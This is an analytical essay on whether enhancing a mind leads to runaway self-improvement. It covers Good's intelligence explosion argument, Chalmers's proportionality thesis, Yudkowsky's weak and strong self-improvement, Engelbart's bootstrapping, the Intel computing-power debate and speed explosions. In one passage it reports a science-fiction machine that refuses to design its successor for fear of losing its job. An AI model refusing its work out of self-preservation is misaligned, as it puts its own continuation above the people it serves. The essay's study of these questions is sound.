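# Closed feedback loops and the intelligence explosion: when does enhancing a mind lead to runaway self-improvement?

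## The intelligence explosion argument and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in ability that would follow if minds could design better minds, and those better minds could do the same. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, and it has since become a standard reason for expecting machines to far exceed human ability. Most of the literature is about computers, but the reasoning also applies to people. A drug, gene edit or brain implant that made scientists smarter might help them find a better one. Whether a given enhancement would start a runaway depends on steps that Good covered in only a sentence or two.

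### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, already had the core of it: set a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly occur. The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about memory, meaning and neural networks. There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Spelled out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs like this:

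1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better at designing machines than any human.
4. Humans designed that machine. A better designer than any human can therefore design something better than it.
5. The new machine is in the same position as the first, and can design a better one again.
6. The series continues, and human intelligence falls far behind.

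Good stated the first three steps and the last. The philosopher David Chalmers added the fourth and fifth in *The Singularity* (2010). Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't refute the argument, which is only that an explosion follows if there is such a machine.

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth is a little less certain, because Good compared the machine with "any man", whereas large teams design computers. A machine could be better than each engineer on a team but worse than the whole team working together. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, so this problem would probably only delay the explosion.

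### The step that Good left unstated

The fifth step is the weak one. Good's definition compares the machine with humans, but it doesn't compare the second machine with the first. Suppose the first machine, A, designs the best successor it can, B. To design something better than itself, B has to be a better designer than A was, and being better at chess, prose or proving theorems isn't enough. So the argument also assumes that each gain in intelligence improves the ability to make the next one.

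Let I(X) be the intelligence of a machine X, and D(X) the intelligence of the best machine that X can design. If A was the best machine humans could build, Good's definition implies that D(A) > I(A). The explosion also requires D(X) > I(X) for B, B's successor, and every later machine in the series, which does not follow from any definition.

Chalmers saw this and named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy (2015) summarizes it in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the thesis holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind the whole argument. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he also objects that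 Chalmers conflates design capabilities with intelligence. The objection is fair as far as it goes. Intelligence and design skill usually occur together in people, but the argument requires this to hold for minds that nobody has observed.

Chalmers has a partial answer. As *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) reports it, the argument doesn't need a general quantity called intelligence, only a capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other capacities of practical importance. That capacity could be skill at designing AI systems. The carry-over from one design to the next then looks more plausible, though someone still has to show that it happens. They would also have to show that design skill correlates with other important capacities, because a machine could become superb at designing designers and remain mediocre at medicine.

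Self-improvement can stall even when every improvement contributes to the next, because the gains can shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied repeatedly to its own code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is no further gain.

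A machine that can design a better one might not do so. Chalmers sets aside disinclination, along with disasters and active prevention, as "defeaters". Good had come across disinclination in a science-fiction story, where a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. But Yampolskiy points out that a system that merely buys more memory gets no better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at getting better, would require it to engineer a faster kind of memory. Good's machine could be doing either, so his reply doesn't show that it would improve itself recursively.

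### Minsky's self-model

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in September 1966 that to improve itself substantially, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Programs at the time fell short because they could deal only with programs much simpler than themselves. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage, which also predicts a "rapid evolutionary process" once programs have a genuine capacity for self-improvement. In a sentence that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky describes the machine improving "both itself and its model of itself".

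The second half of that phrase adds a condition missing from Good's three sentences. A machine that rebuilt itself but kept its old self-model would base its next redesign on an out-of-date description of itself. Good wavered on how much understanding is needed to design an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens by claiming that the design requires knowing more about the human brain, human thought, or both. A few paragraphs later he allows that the designer might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics, since a neural network with the right parameters would learn most of it from experience, much as a child does.

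### Vinge and the amplified human

Good and Minsky wrote about machines, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge also included enhanced humans in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

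Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, a term that now also covers drugs, genes, implants and training. He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He counted any improvement in people's access to information as amplification, and thought that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. By that measure amplified humans were common in 1993, but workstations alone did not cause an intelligence explosion. They did help engineers design better workstations, which is a kind of feedback loop, but the engineers' brains stayed the same. For that reason, Yampolskiy classes today's mixture of improving software and unenhanced scientists as "indirect" improvement at most.

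Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than a faster clock speed. He asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed would reach a single human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and added that the answer might differ if someone had cleverly rewired the mind first. Chalmers similarly separates a "speed explosion", in which faster processors design still faster processors, from an intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, though he thinks they would work particularly well together.

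Vinge also described how machines could improve greatly without runaway self-improvement. If engineers could not automate the growing complexity of hardware design, the performance curves would level off, leaving very powerful machines that nobody could improve further. He expected people to remember that period as a golden age, and also as an end of progress.

### Three things people mean by "singularity"

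The word "singularity", from Vinge's title, now covers at least three claims, and arguments about enhancement go wrong when people switch between them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished the three in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). "Accelerating change", which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. "Event horizon", Vinge's school, is the claim that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than the past. Its strong form is that the future becomes entirely unpredictable, because predicting what such a mind would do requires being as smart as it is. The third claim is the intelligence explosion itself. Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims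 support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity) past the arrival of superhuman AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools.

Suppose that doctors found a treatment that raised every newborn's ability well above that of anyone now living, and that no one could improve on it. Those children would make the future hard to predict, so the event-horizon claim would come true within a generation. Technology would probably advance faster too, but this would be a one-time increase in pace, and accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense can happen without smarter minds. There would be no intelligence explosion, because nothing the children discovered would raise ability again. So evidence that an enhancement would transform the world is not evidence that it would lead to runaway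 self-improvement.

Chalmers uses "singularity" only for Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Physical limits presumably rule out infinite growth, but an explosion could still take intelligence far beyond human ability before reaching those limits.

### One-off enhancement, redesign and the closed loop

A *one-off enhancement* raises ability once without changing whatever produces further improvements. Spectacles, for example, help the wearer read better for years, but reading better doesn't improve the lenses. Whether an enhancement is one-off depends on the whole arrangement, including who uses it. If a lens grinder with poor sight wears the same spectacles, the next pair they make may be slightly better.

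*Redesign* is a change to the mechanisms that produce a system's intelligence, as opposed to its knowledge, tools or speed. It is like rebuilding a car's engine, whereas a driver who learns a short cut, buys a map or presses harder on the accelerator arrives sooner without changing the car.

In a *closed loop*, each gain improves whatever produces the next gain. A savings account at compound interest works this way, since this year's interest joins the sum that earns next year's. A closed loop doesn't have to involve redesign or explosive growth, and an account earning one percent a year involves neither. A large improvement can also happen without a closed loop. For example, a mechanic can rebuild an engine to a very high standard without improving the shop that will rebuild the next one.

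### Four questions for any proposed enhancement

These distinctions, together with the premise that Good left unstated, give a judge of any enhancement four things to ask.

1. **What improves what?** Name the thing that gets better and the thing that did the improving, then look for a path from the first back to the second. Yudkowsky's example has one: people with brain-computer interfaces use their augmented intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces, which "closes the loop". If the same implants went only to people who never work on implants, directly or indirectly, the path would be missing.

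2. **Is the gain one-off?** Ask what the second gain would be and where it would come from. Chalmers has a useful notion here, the "extendible method", which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote as a method "that can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". A treatment that corrects a deficiency fails this test, since it has nothing left to do once the deficiency is gone.

3. **Can the system redesign itself?** It needs access to its own mechanisms, or to those of a successor, and it needs enough competence to change them for the better and to tell that it has done so. Minsky would add a self-model that keeps up. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement weak when a system only tunes the software it has, and strong when it also gets better at improving itself.

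4. **Do the returns suffice?** For a runaway, in Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission, each improvement must trigger on average more than one further improvement of similar size. The record of ordinary research is discouraging on this point. Thorstad cites economists who found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over those years because the industry kept adding people and money. A closed loop would have to make up for that sort of decline out of its own gains.

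## How to tell whether a feedback loop is closed

Useful inventions nearly always help a little in making the next one, so it is usually easy to find some path from an improvement back to whatever produced it. For example, chip designers use computers, and people who write programming tools use programming tools. It is harder to tell whether this feedback is strong enough to matter. People who agree on every fact about a company or laboratory can still disagree about that, often because they have unknowingly drawn the system's boundaries in different places.

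### Tracing the loop

Four steps make the earlier question, "What improves what?", more precise. They settle many cases, and in the others they at least show what the disagreement is about.

1. Draw a boundary round the system. Decide which people, machines and organisations belong to it, and keep to that decision. A loop that runs through customers and suppliers is invisible if the boundary stops at the company's front door.
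2. List the parts of the improver, meaning whatever finds and makes the improvements, and keep them separate from what it improves. The parts are usually people's brains, their training and their tools.
3. Follow each output to see which part of the improver it reaches, if any. A better microscope returns to a biologist's tools but leaves the biologist's memory as it was.
4. Apply the intervention test. Hold the system's own outputs at an earlier level, let everyone adapt as well as they can, and estimate how much further progress would slow.

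The last step comes from Yudkowsky's online debate in late 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky explained feedback using the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend thinks he has harnessed the power of recursion because his savings have raised his income, but they have raised it only once, because he spends the $500 instead of reinvesting it.

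Suppose he unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference to what he earns. If he invests half of any money he gets, the windfall raises his income, which raises his later investments, and so on. Regularly investing 0.1% of his earnings would also create a loop, but one so weak that it could take a very long time to notice.

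One can run the test by taking away the output or by adding more of it, and the two versions can give different answers. Taking away a surgeon's lamp would stop the operation, but making the lamp ten times brighter wouldn't speed it up. A large slowdown when the output is removed therefore shows that the improver depends on it. To learn whether more output would speed up the improver's work, one has to imagine supplying more.

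### Weak and strong self-improvement

The second step goes back to Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which split any self-improving process into an improver and a "content base", the things the improver works on. He called self-improvement weak when the feedback happens within the content base and the improver's intelligence stays about the same.

He gave two examples of weak self-improvement. In human evolution, natural selection was the improver and genes were the content. Each adaptation for intelligence or language made further adaptations possible and tended to increase the selection pressure for them, but natural selection itself got no smarter. In human culture, brains are the improver and knowledge is the content. Knowing more makes it easier to learn more, and knowledge has grown enormously while running on what he called "essentially constant brainware".

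Self-improvement is strong when gains in the content feed directly back into the intelligence of the improver. Yudkowsky's example was hypothetical: a "seed AI", which would understand and rewrite its own code. (Yampolskiy's weak and strong self-improvement, from the previous section, concern software that modifies itself. Yudkowsky's terms apply to any process, including ones with no computer in them.)

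Culture is already a closed loop by the plain definition, because existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. But the design of the brain is not part of that loop. So we need to ask which parts of the improver a loop includes, as well as whether it is closed. Weak self-improvement can be a very powerful closed loop that leaves out one part of the improver.

Mate choice complicates the evolutionary example. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the 2008 debate, pointed out that brains have long taken part in making new brains, because people choose their mates. Under step 3, this counts as a path from the output back to the improver. Yudkowsky answered that sexual selection only adds pressure towards certain traits, and that nobody ever chose a partner for a slight mutation in his visual cortex that was useless in itself but would make better mutations possible later. He seems right that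 mate choice didn't give evolution foresight, but the path still exists, so it would be more accurate to call evolution "nearly constant in the respect that matters" than "constant".

Strong self-improvement needn't be fast. Suppose programmers write the routine that an AI uses to search its memory, and the AI then improves it. The AI is now a partial cause of its own memory search, and if it becomes more intelligent for any reason, it may be able to improve the routine again. Yudkowsky called this "self-encapsulation". He noted that a second round of improvement doesn't guarantee a third, and that if the AI has taken over only a few small components, the effect will be small compared with the programmers' own work. He also warned against inferring the speed of strong self-improvement from the history of culture, because culture grew through a constant but already powerful intelligence, while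 a seed AI would begin with a very weak one. The AI's self-improvement could be slower than exponential early on and faster than exponential later.

### Baum's challenge: culture changes thinking itself

In July 2006 Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied on a mailing list in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006). By then he had retreated a little from the 2002 paper. He called cultural growth accelerating rather than exponential, doubted whether human evolution had accelerated at all, and claimed only that it should be possible to build some minds that improve themselves strongly.

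One of the two arguments in Baum's message was that the top level of an intelligent system may be very simple and may never need to change. He compared it to an auctioneer who knows only how to compare bids and pick the highest. All the intelligence is in the bidders, and the whole system can become as intelligent as you like while the auctioneer stays the same. If so, having a top level that never changes does not hold the system back.

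His other argument, about culture, was that language let people pass on what he called thought-programs, which others could then improve. His examples were the axiomatic method and recursion, human discoveries that make anyone who learns them a better thinker. He suspected that even our ability to work out what others are thinking comes partly from bedtime stories and fiction. Improvements like these change how the improver works, rather than only adding to content outside it.

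Yudkowsky replied to the point about the auctioneer that an agent can apply all of its intelligence to improving itself, and that it hardly matters which level contributes most. That is fair, but it concedes that a process isn't weak merely because some part of it stays fixed. Every self-improving system has fixed parts, and what matters is how much of the system's intelligence is in them.

He agreed that much of our mental software could well be cultural, but disagreed about what it runs on. He called this firmware, meaning the inherited machinery of the brain that no one can reach by thinking. Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers had taught to communicate, picked up some interesting parts of human culture but was not going to learn enough to enter college. He wrote that "nothing happens" when the advice to try to falsify your theories is carved on a rock. The same advice works on a person because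 it directs an enormously complex machine that no human built.

He also replied with what he admitted looked like a cheap shot: "Try thinking your neurons into running at 200MHz instead of 200Hz." People also can't think their way to a hundred times as much brain, though hard drives had been growing by about that factor every ten years. These examples concern hardware, whose limits are easy to see. Evolution designed the firmware too, so he thought equally large improvements were probably possible there.

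The reply shows that culture has never reached one part of the improver, but it gives much less evidence of how large the gains from reaching it would be. A bonobo with human teaching doesn't become a scientist, but Yudkowsky allowed that a human child raised in isolation "may not be much more than a chimp". He thought this told us little about where the software is stored, since a child raised in total darkness would end up blind, and nobody would conclude that sunlight contains the code for the visual cortex. Brains and culture are both necessary, so taking either away is disastrous, and neither experiment shows how much each contributes.

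Knowledge has grown many times over during recorded history while the brain has barely changed, so the historical record can't show how much difference changing the brain would make. Baum is right that culture shapes thought more deeply than the phrase "content base" suggests. Yudkowsky is also right that we can't infer from history what would happen if people could redesign the parts of the mind that culture doesn't reach. He expected the gains to be huge, but acknowledged that this was a bet.

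### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart set out to build a closed loop. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a research plan from the Stanford Research Institute, he proposed using computers to raise people's ability to solve complex problems, and he recommended starting with computer programmers. One of his practical reasons was that a program is easier to judge than most intellectual work, because one can check whether it works. But he put most weight on the fact that the research itself needed a lot of programming, so any gain in programmers' ability would speed up the research.

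He called this the plan's "regenerative feature". His researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". He saw that this double role would cause confusion, so he gave the tools under development a different name from the tools in use, although they might be the same objects. In a passage reproduced in *Key Quotes*, an online selection of his writing, he complained that most people who thought about computers and the intellect imagined only a "one-pass improvement". They missed what would happen when better ways of handling symbols led to better thinking, which then led to still better ways of handling them.

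Engelbart later recalled that he first used the word "bootstrapping" to mean improving the laboratory's capability with its own output. The Doug Engelbart Institute describes the method as making the development team the first users of their own results. The team seems to have done this. In a discussion on Brown University's website, a colleague named Jeff remembered that they built tools and a store of knowledge about those tools, and said it was still very hard to get software developers to work that way. In 1968 the team demonstrated interactive, hyperlinked and networked computing, years before it came into general use.

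Engelbart defined the improver broadly, as humans together with their language, artifacts and methods, and the training that ties these together. Later he extended the idea to organisations. In the Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ*, an organisation's "A" activity is its ordinary work and its "B" activity is improving how it does that work. He also wanted organisations to improve their capability for improvement. He had clearly thought about recursion, and his laboratory's outputs did feed back into the improver's tools, methods and training, though they did not change the researchers' brains.

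This made the plan "insufficiently recursive", according to Yudkowsky. In the 2008 debate, Hanson had suggested that Engelbart was a good historical candidate for someone who might have taken over the world by compounding the gains from tools that make tools. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why this couldn't have worked.

His first point was that the work of finding good sentences and good arguments is hidden in the brain, where no word processor can help. Engelbart wrote with delight about cutting and pasting text instead of fighting with a typewriter. If he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into that fight, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. In general, if a tool removes work that took up a tenth of someone's time, their output can rise by at most a ninth, however good the tool is. Faster typing also does little to produce better ideas for tools, and those ideas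 are what would have to compound.

The other reason was how much progress came from outside. A laboratory that produces only 1% of the progress it uses, and makes itself 50% more productive, speeds up its total progress by half a percent, because the other 99% still arrives from outside at the same rate. A boundary drawn around the laboratory therefore leaves out most of what produces that progress.

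The second argument is stronger than the first because it relies only on the observation that computing is a huge collective effort. Yudkowsky made up the 20% and 2% figures as illustrations, and he said he was reading between the lines of a single paper. Michael Nielsen (2015), in working notes on Engelbart's report, gives a reason to think small changes can matter more than these figures suggest. Engelbart distinguished a person's basic capabilities from the large repertoire of skills built on them, and a tiny change to a basic capability may spread through the whole repertoire. Nielsen's example is Scrivener, a program for writers that keeps research notes separate from the draft. Disciplined writers could always do this by hand, but he thinks the program's constant cues change the results a great deal.

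Neither of them measured anything. To decide between them, someone would have had to put half of Engelbart's team back on its 1962 equipment, let the other half keep the 1968 tools, and compare how quickly each half developed the next set. The actual history is compatible with a real but modest loop. The mouse came into use worldwide, but the laboratory did not become dominant. Its inventions spread through the wider economy, where other people improved them.

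### Intel on ten-year-old computers

The chip maker Intel is a better test case, because its output is easy to describe and people who had worked there could say what it was for. Tyler had argued repeatedly that Moore's law must already be recursive, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only 1998-era computers. He then asked how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that they could use the speed without learning the technology.

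He guessed that not much would happen in either case. Capacity might double every 19 months or every 17, instead of every 18. He reasoned that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computing, so computing probably wasn't holding its engineers back. They could also cluster many old machines together if they had to.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles nearly seven times in ten years, which is about a hundredfold increase. Yudkowsky was therefore guessing that using computers a hundred times less powerful would slow progress by about 5%. If that were true, the loop through Intel's own computers would exist but be almost too weak to matter.

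Yudkowsky said he would stand corrected if anyone from Intel knew better. A commenter called Jed, who had worked there and had run the AI lab during two years in process engineering, replied that more computing power did lead to faster progress. He wrote that the relationship was probably close to linear and the multiplier was "not small". Shrinking a design to smaller transistors changes its physics in ways that are hard to predict, so the engineers depended heavily on simulation. Clusters of old machines were a poor substitute, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors, and changing such software was harder still. Yudkowsky answered that he'd had no idea how much Intel relied on physics simulations.

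When asked for rough numbers, Jed separated Intel's chip design from its process development. He guessed that the speed of design cycles would scale closely with computing power if everything else stayed the same. With machines from ten years ahead, design cycles might run hundreds of times faster. With machines hundreds of times weaker, designers would have to be extremely conservative, and new designs would appear much more slowly. Process development, the work of making smaller features on silicon, requires a lot of physical experiments, and many of those wouldn't go any faster with more computing power, so to be cautious he assumed that computing power made no difference there.

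Jed thought Yudkowsky's claim was wrong, and it almost certainly was wrong about design. But Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, and Jed said the manufacturing process limits this number. On his cautious assumption, Yudkowsky's guess of a month either way could still be roughly right for transistor counts, though far off for what designers do with the transistors. If better simulations do speed up process development, as Jed's remark about shrinking suggests and another commenter insisted, the guess is wrong for both. Jed was thinking aloud when he offered his figures, and nobody in the exchange had data.

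He also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The extra computing power had gone into handling the extra complexity. So Intel's designers could depend completely on Intel's previous chips and still take just as long to design each new generation. A loop can be closed and strong in this sense without accelerating.

Yudkowsky imagined a much tighter loop in which the researchers themselves ran on the chips they designed. In reality, Intel's engineers used the chips to run their simulations but still thought at the same speed.

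### Does civilisation already improve itself?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a special kind of loop, because people have always been improving their means of improvement. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, a book extract, Vinding argues that the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones, and that human ingenuity is one component in a large system. That system already includes superhuman abilities, since computers do calculations for designers that no person could do.

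Magnus Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that superhuman intelligences are all around us in the form of people collaborating through software. Naam's example of one that improves itself was Intel, whose faster chips allow better simulations and design software, which lead to faster chips. Yet Intel's and Google's growth had both slowed as the companies got bigger. Naam concluded that positive feedback is powerful but doesn't always run away, because other forces slow it.

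Naam's conclusion is sound, but Jed's account of design cycles supports it better than Naam's own evidence does. Naam pointed to slower growth in Google's revenue, staff and servers, but that growth depends on markets and competitors as much as on how fast a company gets better at its work. A firm could keep getting better at designing chips while losing customers.

Hanson's version of the objection is the most general. In the debate he observed that people can describe almost any new thing as unprecedented or as another instance of something familiar, depending on the abstractions they choose. Growth through one channel had opened up further channels before, and an AI that becomes smart enough to change its own architecture might be another such case. If "closed" depends on the level of description, then calling seed AI closed and civilisation open only restates the conclusion.

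Yudkowsky's first reply, the weaker of two, was that extending old trends will miss the effect of a new feedback loop if the description is too coarse to show the loop. That is true, but Hanson could respond that a description fine enough to make every machine look unique will always hide the resemblance to earlier cases, so neither can win the argument by objecting to the other's level of abstraction.

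The other reply was that recursion is a matter of degree, so one should ask how Intel's progress would change if its engineers had much more or much less computing power. The answer indicates how closed the loop is, and people can debate it even if they use different words. Tyler and Yudkowsky could have argued for years over whether Intel was "recursive", but a man who had worked there could correct them once the question was how many months the next generation would take.

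Hanson asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a tremendous effect and a merely fractional one, and said he could see how to define this in a very simple model but not in a realistic one. The lack of a clear line isn't much of a problem, because one can report the size of the effect instead. "Tools a hundred times worse would slow this by 5%" is informative whether or not anyone calls the loop closed. Realistic models pose a more serious problem, because progress usually has many inputs, and how much one of them matters depends on how plentiful the others are. An estimate for Intel in 2008 might not hold for Intel in 1988, or for a tenfold change instead of a hundredfold one.

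The answer also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Tyler remarked that Intel's chips help people all over the world write the software and make the monitors and keyboards that Intel's engineers use. A test that takes new chips away from Intel alone would leave out these indirect effects. Taking them away from everyone would probably slow Intel much more, since it would also hurt Intel's suppliers and the customers who pay for its factories. Both boundaries are valid, but people who choose different ones will get different numbers and may mistakenly think they disagree about how much chips help Intel.

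The test supports the critics when applied to civilisation as a whole. If today's scientists had to work with the instruments, books and methods of 1800, discovery would almost certainly slow to a small fraction of its present rate. Civilisation is therefore a strongly closed loop by Yudkowsky's own measure. He more or less accepted this when he said that humanity was already exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere.

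Only a narrower version of his distinction remains. The loop has not so far passed through the design of the brain, and a test that varies everything except the brain can't show what would happen if it did. Vinding doubts that human software engineers are the main bottleneck in building better machines. Even if they were, he argues, a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into limits on hardware production and energy, and the task would again be to advance the whole economy. On this view, bringing one more part into the loop gives a burst of progress that lasts until some other part becomes the constraint.

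So the disagreement is about how much of the work of improvement the new part does, and how soon something else limits progress. Being able to redesign hidden mental labour would matter enormously if that labour is most of the work, as Yudkowsky said of Engelbart's writers, but much less if progress is mostly limited by factories and experiments, as Jed said of much process development. The answer may well differ between fields.

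### Two other meanings of "closed"

Writers on AI may also call a loop closed when no human takes part in it, which has little to do with whether the loop feeds back to its source. Engelbart's loop did feed back to its source, though it consisted largely of humans. Yampolskiy's optimising compiler rewrites itself with no human taking part, yet its gains soon run out. In 2002 Yudkowsky gave the two questions separate scales. One ranks how far an AI's improvements open up new possible improvements, and the other ranks how much of the development comes from the AI and how much from its programmers. The second scale includes a stage at which the AI does a significant share of the work while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. Removing people may make a loop faster if they were the slow part, but it doesn't create a path back to the improver if the loop lacked one.

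"Closed" can also mean that no outside evidence enters the loop, as when an AI system trains only on material it has produced itself. Neither of the worked cases is closed in this sense, because Engelbart's programmers could run a program to find out whether it worked, and Intel's process engineers ran physical experiments on silicon. If someone proved that a mind learning only from its own output must eventually stagnate, we still wouldn't know whether the same is true of a mind with a laboratory.

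## What a one-off enhancement can and cannot do

Engineers could get much more out of a mind without repeatedly changing its design. They could run it faster, copy it, or raise its ability once and leave it at the new level. Real projects would probably combine these methods, but their effects differ, so it helps to consider them separately. Any of them could change the world a great deal. Whether it could also start runaway self-improvement depends on what the faster, copied or improved mind then works on.

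### The same mind, a thousand times faster

In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) estimated what speed alone could do for an AI with human-level ability and no capacity to improve itself. He assumed that after ten years, computers of the same price would be 1,000 times faster. The same software could then read an average book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

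These figures are rough. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires speed to double every year, whereas doubling every 18 months gives only about a hundredfold gain. A book that takes a person five hours would take 18 seconds at 1,000 times the speed, rather than one second. The lifetime figure is about right, since two weeks at that speed equals 38 years.

Hall found it hard not to think of such a mind as more powerful than a human one, but he still tried to separate speed from what a mind can learn, because a slow computer can in principle compute whatever a fast one can. Chalmers makes the same separation by stipulating that a gain in speed with no other relevant change doesn't count as a gain in intelligence. Like Vinge, the AI researcher Toby Walsh uses the example of a dog. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at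 chess, however fast it thinks. This is a good reason to doubt that speed expands what a mind can learn, but a weaker reason to doubt what fast humans could do, because human minds can already do science, and nobody knows how much they would discover in another ten thousand years.

Suppose a laboratory makes ten discoveries a year, and someone speeds up its staff and equipment a thousandfold. Its rate rises once, to 10,000 discoveries a year, and then stays there. In general, if the laboratory's knowledge after t years at normal speed would be K(t), then after t years at m times the speed it is K(mt). Its knowledge follows the same course, m times as fast. At a thousand times the speed, a field that would have run out of findable results in 300 years runs out in less than four months.

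If the field's knowledge was already doubling every 20 years, it would now double about once a week. This growth compounds because of a feedback loop that the culture already had, though from outside it might look like an intelligence explosion. The speed-up only makes that loop run faster, and it wouldn't create a loop in a field that had none.

### When the researchers run on their own chips

The multiplier can grow. If the fast minds design computer chips and then move onto them, each gain in speed shortens the wait for the next, a process called the speed explosion. In Chalmers's version, processor speed doubles with every two years of design work. Human-level AIs spend two years on the first doubling. Running on the new processors, they finish the second in one year, the third in six months, the fourth in three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there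 would have been infinitely many doublings. If each generation of designers were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level in the same four years.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky worked this out for the chip industry. He imagined that Intel's engineers, its customers and investors, and everyone else were uploads, people whose brains ran as software, and that they all ran on the chips Intel's factories produced. Robots let them do physical work at the new pace. He didn't think this was realistic, and he thought a scenario with merely faster researchers left out the most interesting part of the problem, which is better minds.

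Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced, and v(y) the speed of the chips they have developed by then. Since they experience time at the speed of their chips,

dy/dt = v(y),

where t is ordinary calendar time. If v doubles with every 18 months of experienced time, y goes to infinity at a definite date. Nothing can really compute an infinite amount in a finite time, so at some point v must flatten out. The equation still holds when it does. Yudkowsky considered a ten-year stall in chip progress beginning in 2020. If the uploads had started at human speed in 2008, they would have had eight doublings by then and be running 256 times faster, so they would get through the stall in about two weeks.

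In the intervention test, the uploads are given chips from six doublings ahead, without the knowledge that went into them. Their progress per calendar year immediately rises 64-fold. The real Intel's engineers would have kept thinking at their old speed if they had been given the same chips.

The uploads keep redesigning their chips but never change their own minds. For them, each new generation of chips still takes 18 months of work, and the only difference they might notice is that the planets move more slowly. So a closed loop can run through a mind that doesn't change. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about a society of simulated agents with ever more computing power. A speed explosion, measured in physical time, is inevitable there, but an intelligence explosion is not. Ordinary humans outside would soon be unable to perceive the events as an intelligence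 explosion, so it is doubtful in what sense one would have happened.

The argument is much weaker if factories and experiments don't speed up along with the engineers. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 18 months, of which 12 are spent on thinking and simulation and 6 on physical work that takes just as long for uploads as for anyone else. The first generation takes 18 months, the second 12, the third 9 and the fourth 7.5, with the intervals shrinking towards six months. Chips would end up improving three times as fast as before, but at a steady pace, with no date at which their speed became infinite.

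Yudkowsky included robots to remove this obstacle. He said that if the real limit was how quickly people could sense and handle things, the equation should use the speed of sensors and manipulators instead of the speed of chips. But some steps in making chips involve heat and chemistry, and faster robot arms don't shorten those. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, sceptics still often ask whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough to drive such rapid progress.

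### More copies of the same mind

If a company could easily copy a good engineer, it could have a thousand of them tomorrow. It would get much more work done, but probably wouldn't make a thousand times the progress, because some tasks have to wait for the results of others. Yudkowsky made this point when he said ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

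Copies also have the same blind spots, at least until their experiences differ, so a thousand copies of one person might all get stuck in the same place. Hall suggests that one researcher, even with unlimited time and memory, could get so set in his ways that he stopped finding anything new. Scientific communities avoid this because people with different biases try different approaches, and eventually one of them fits the problem.

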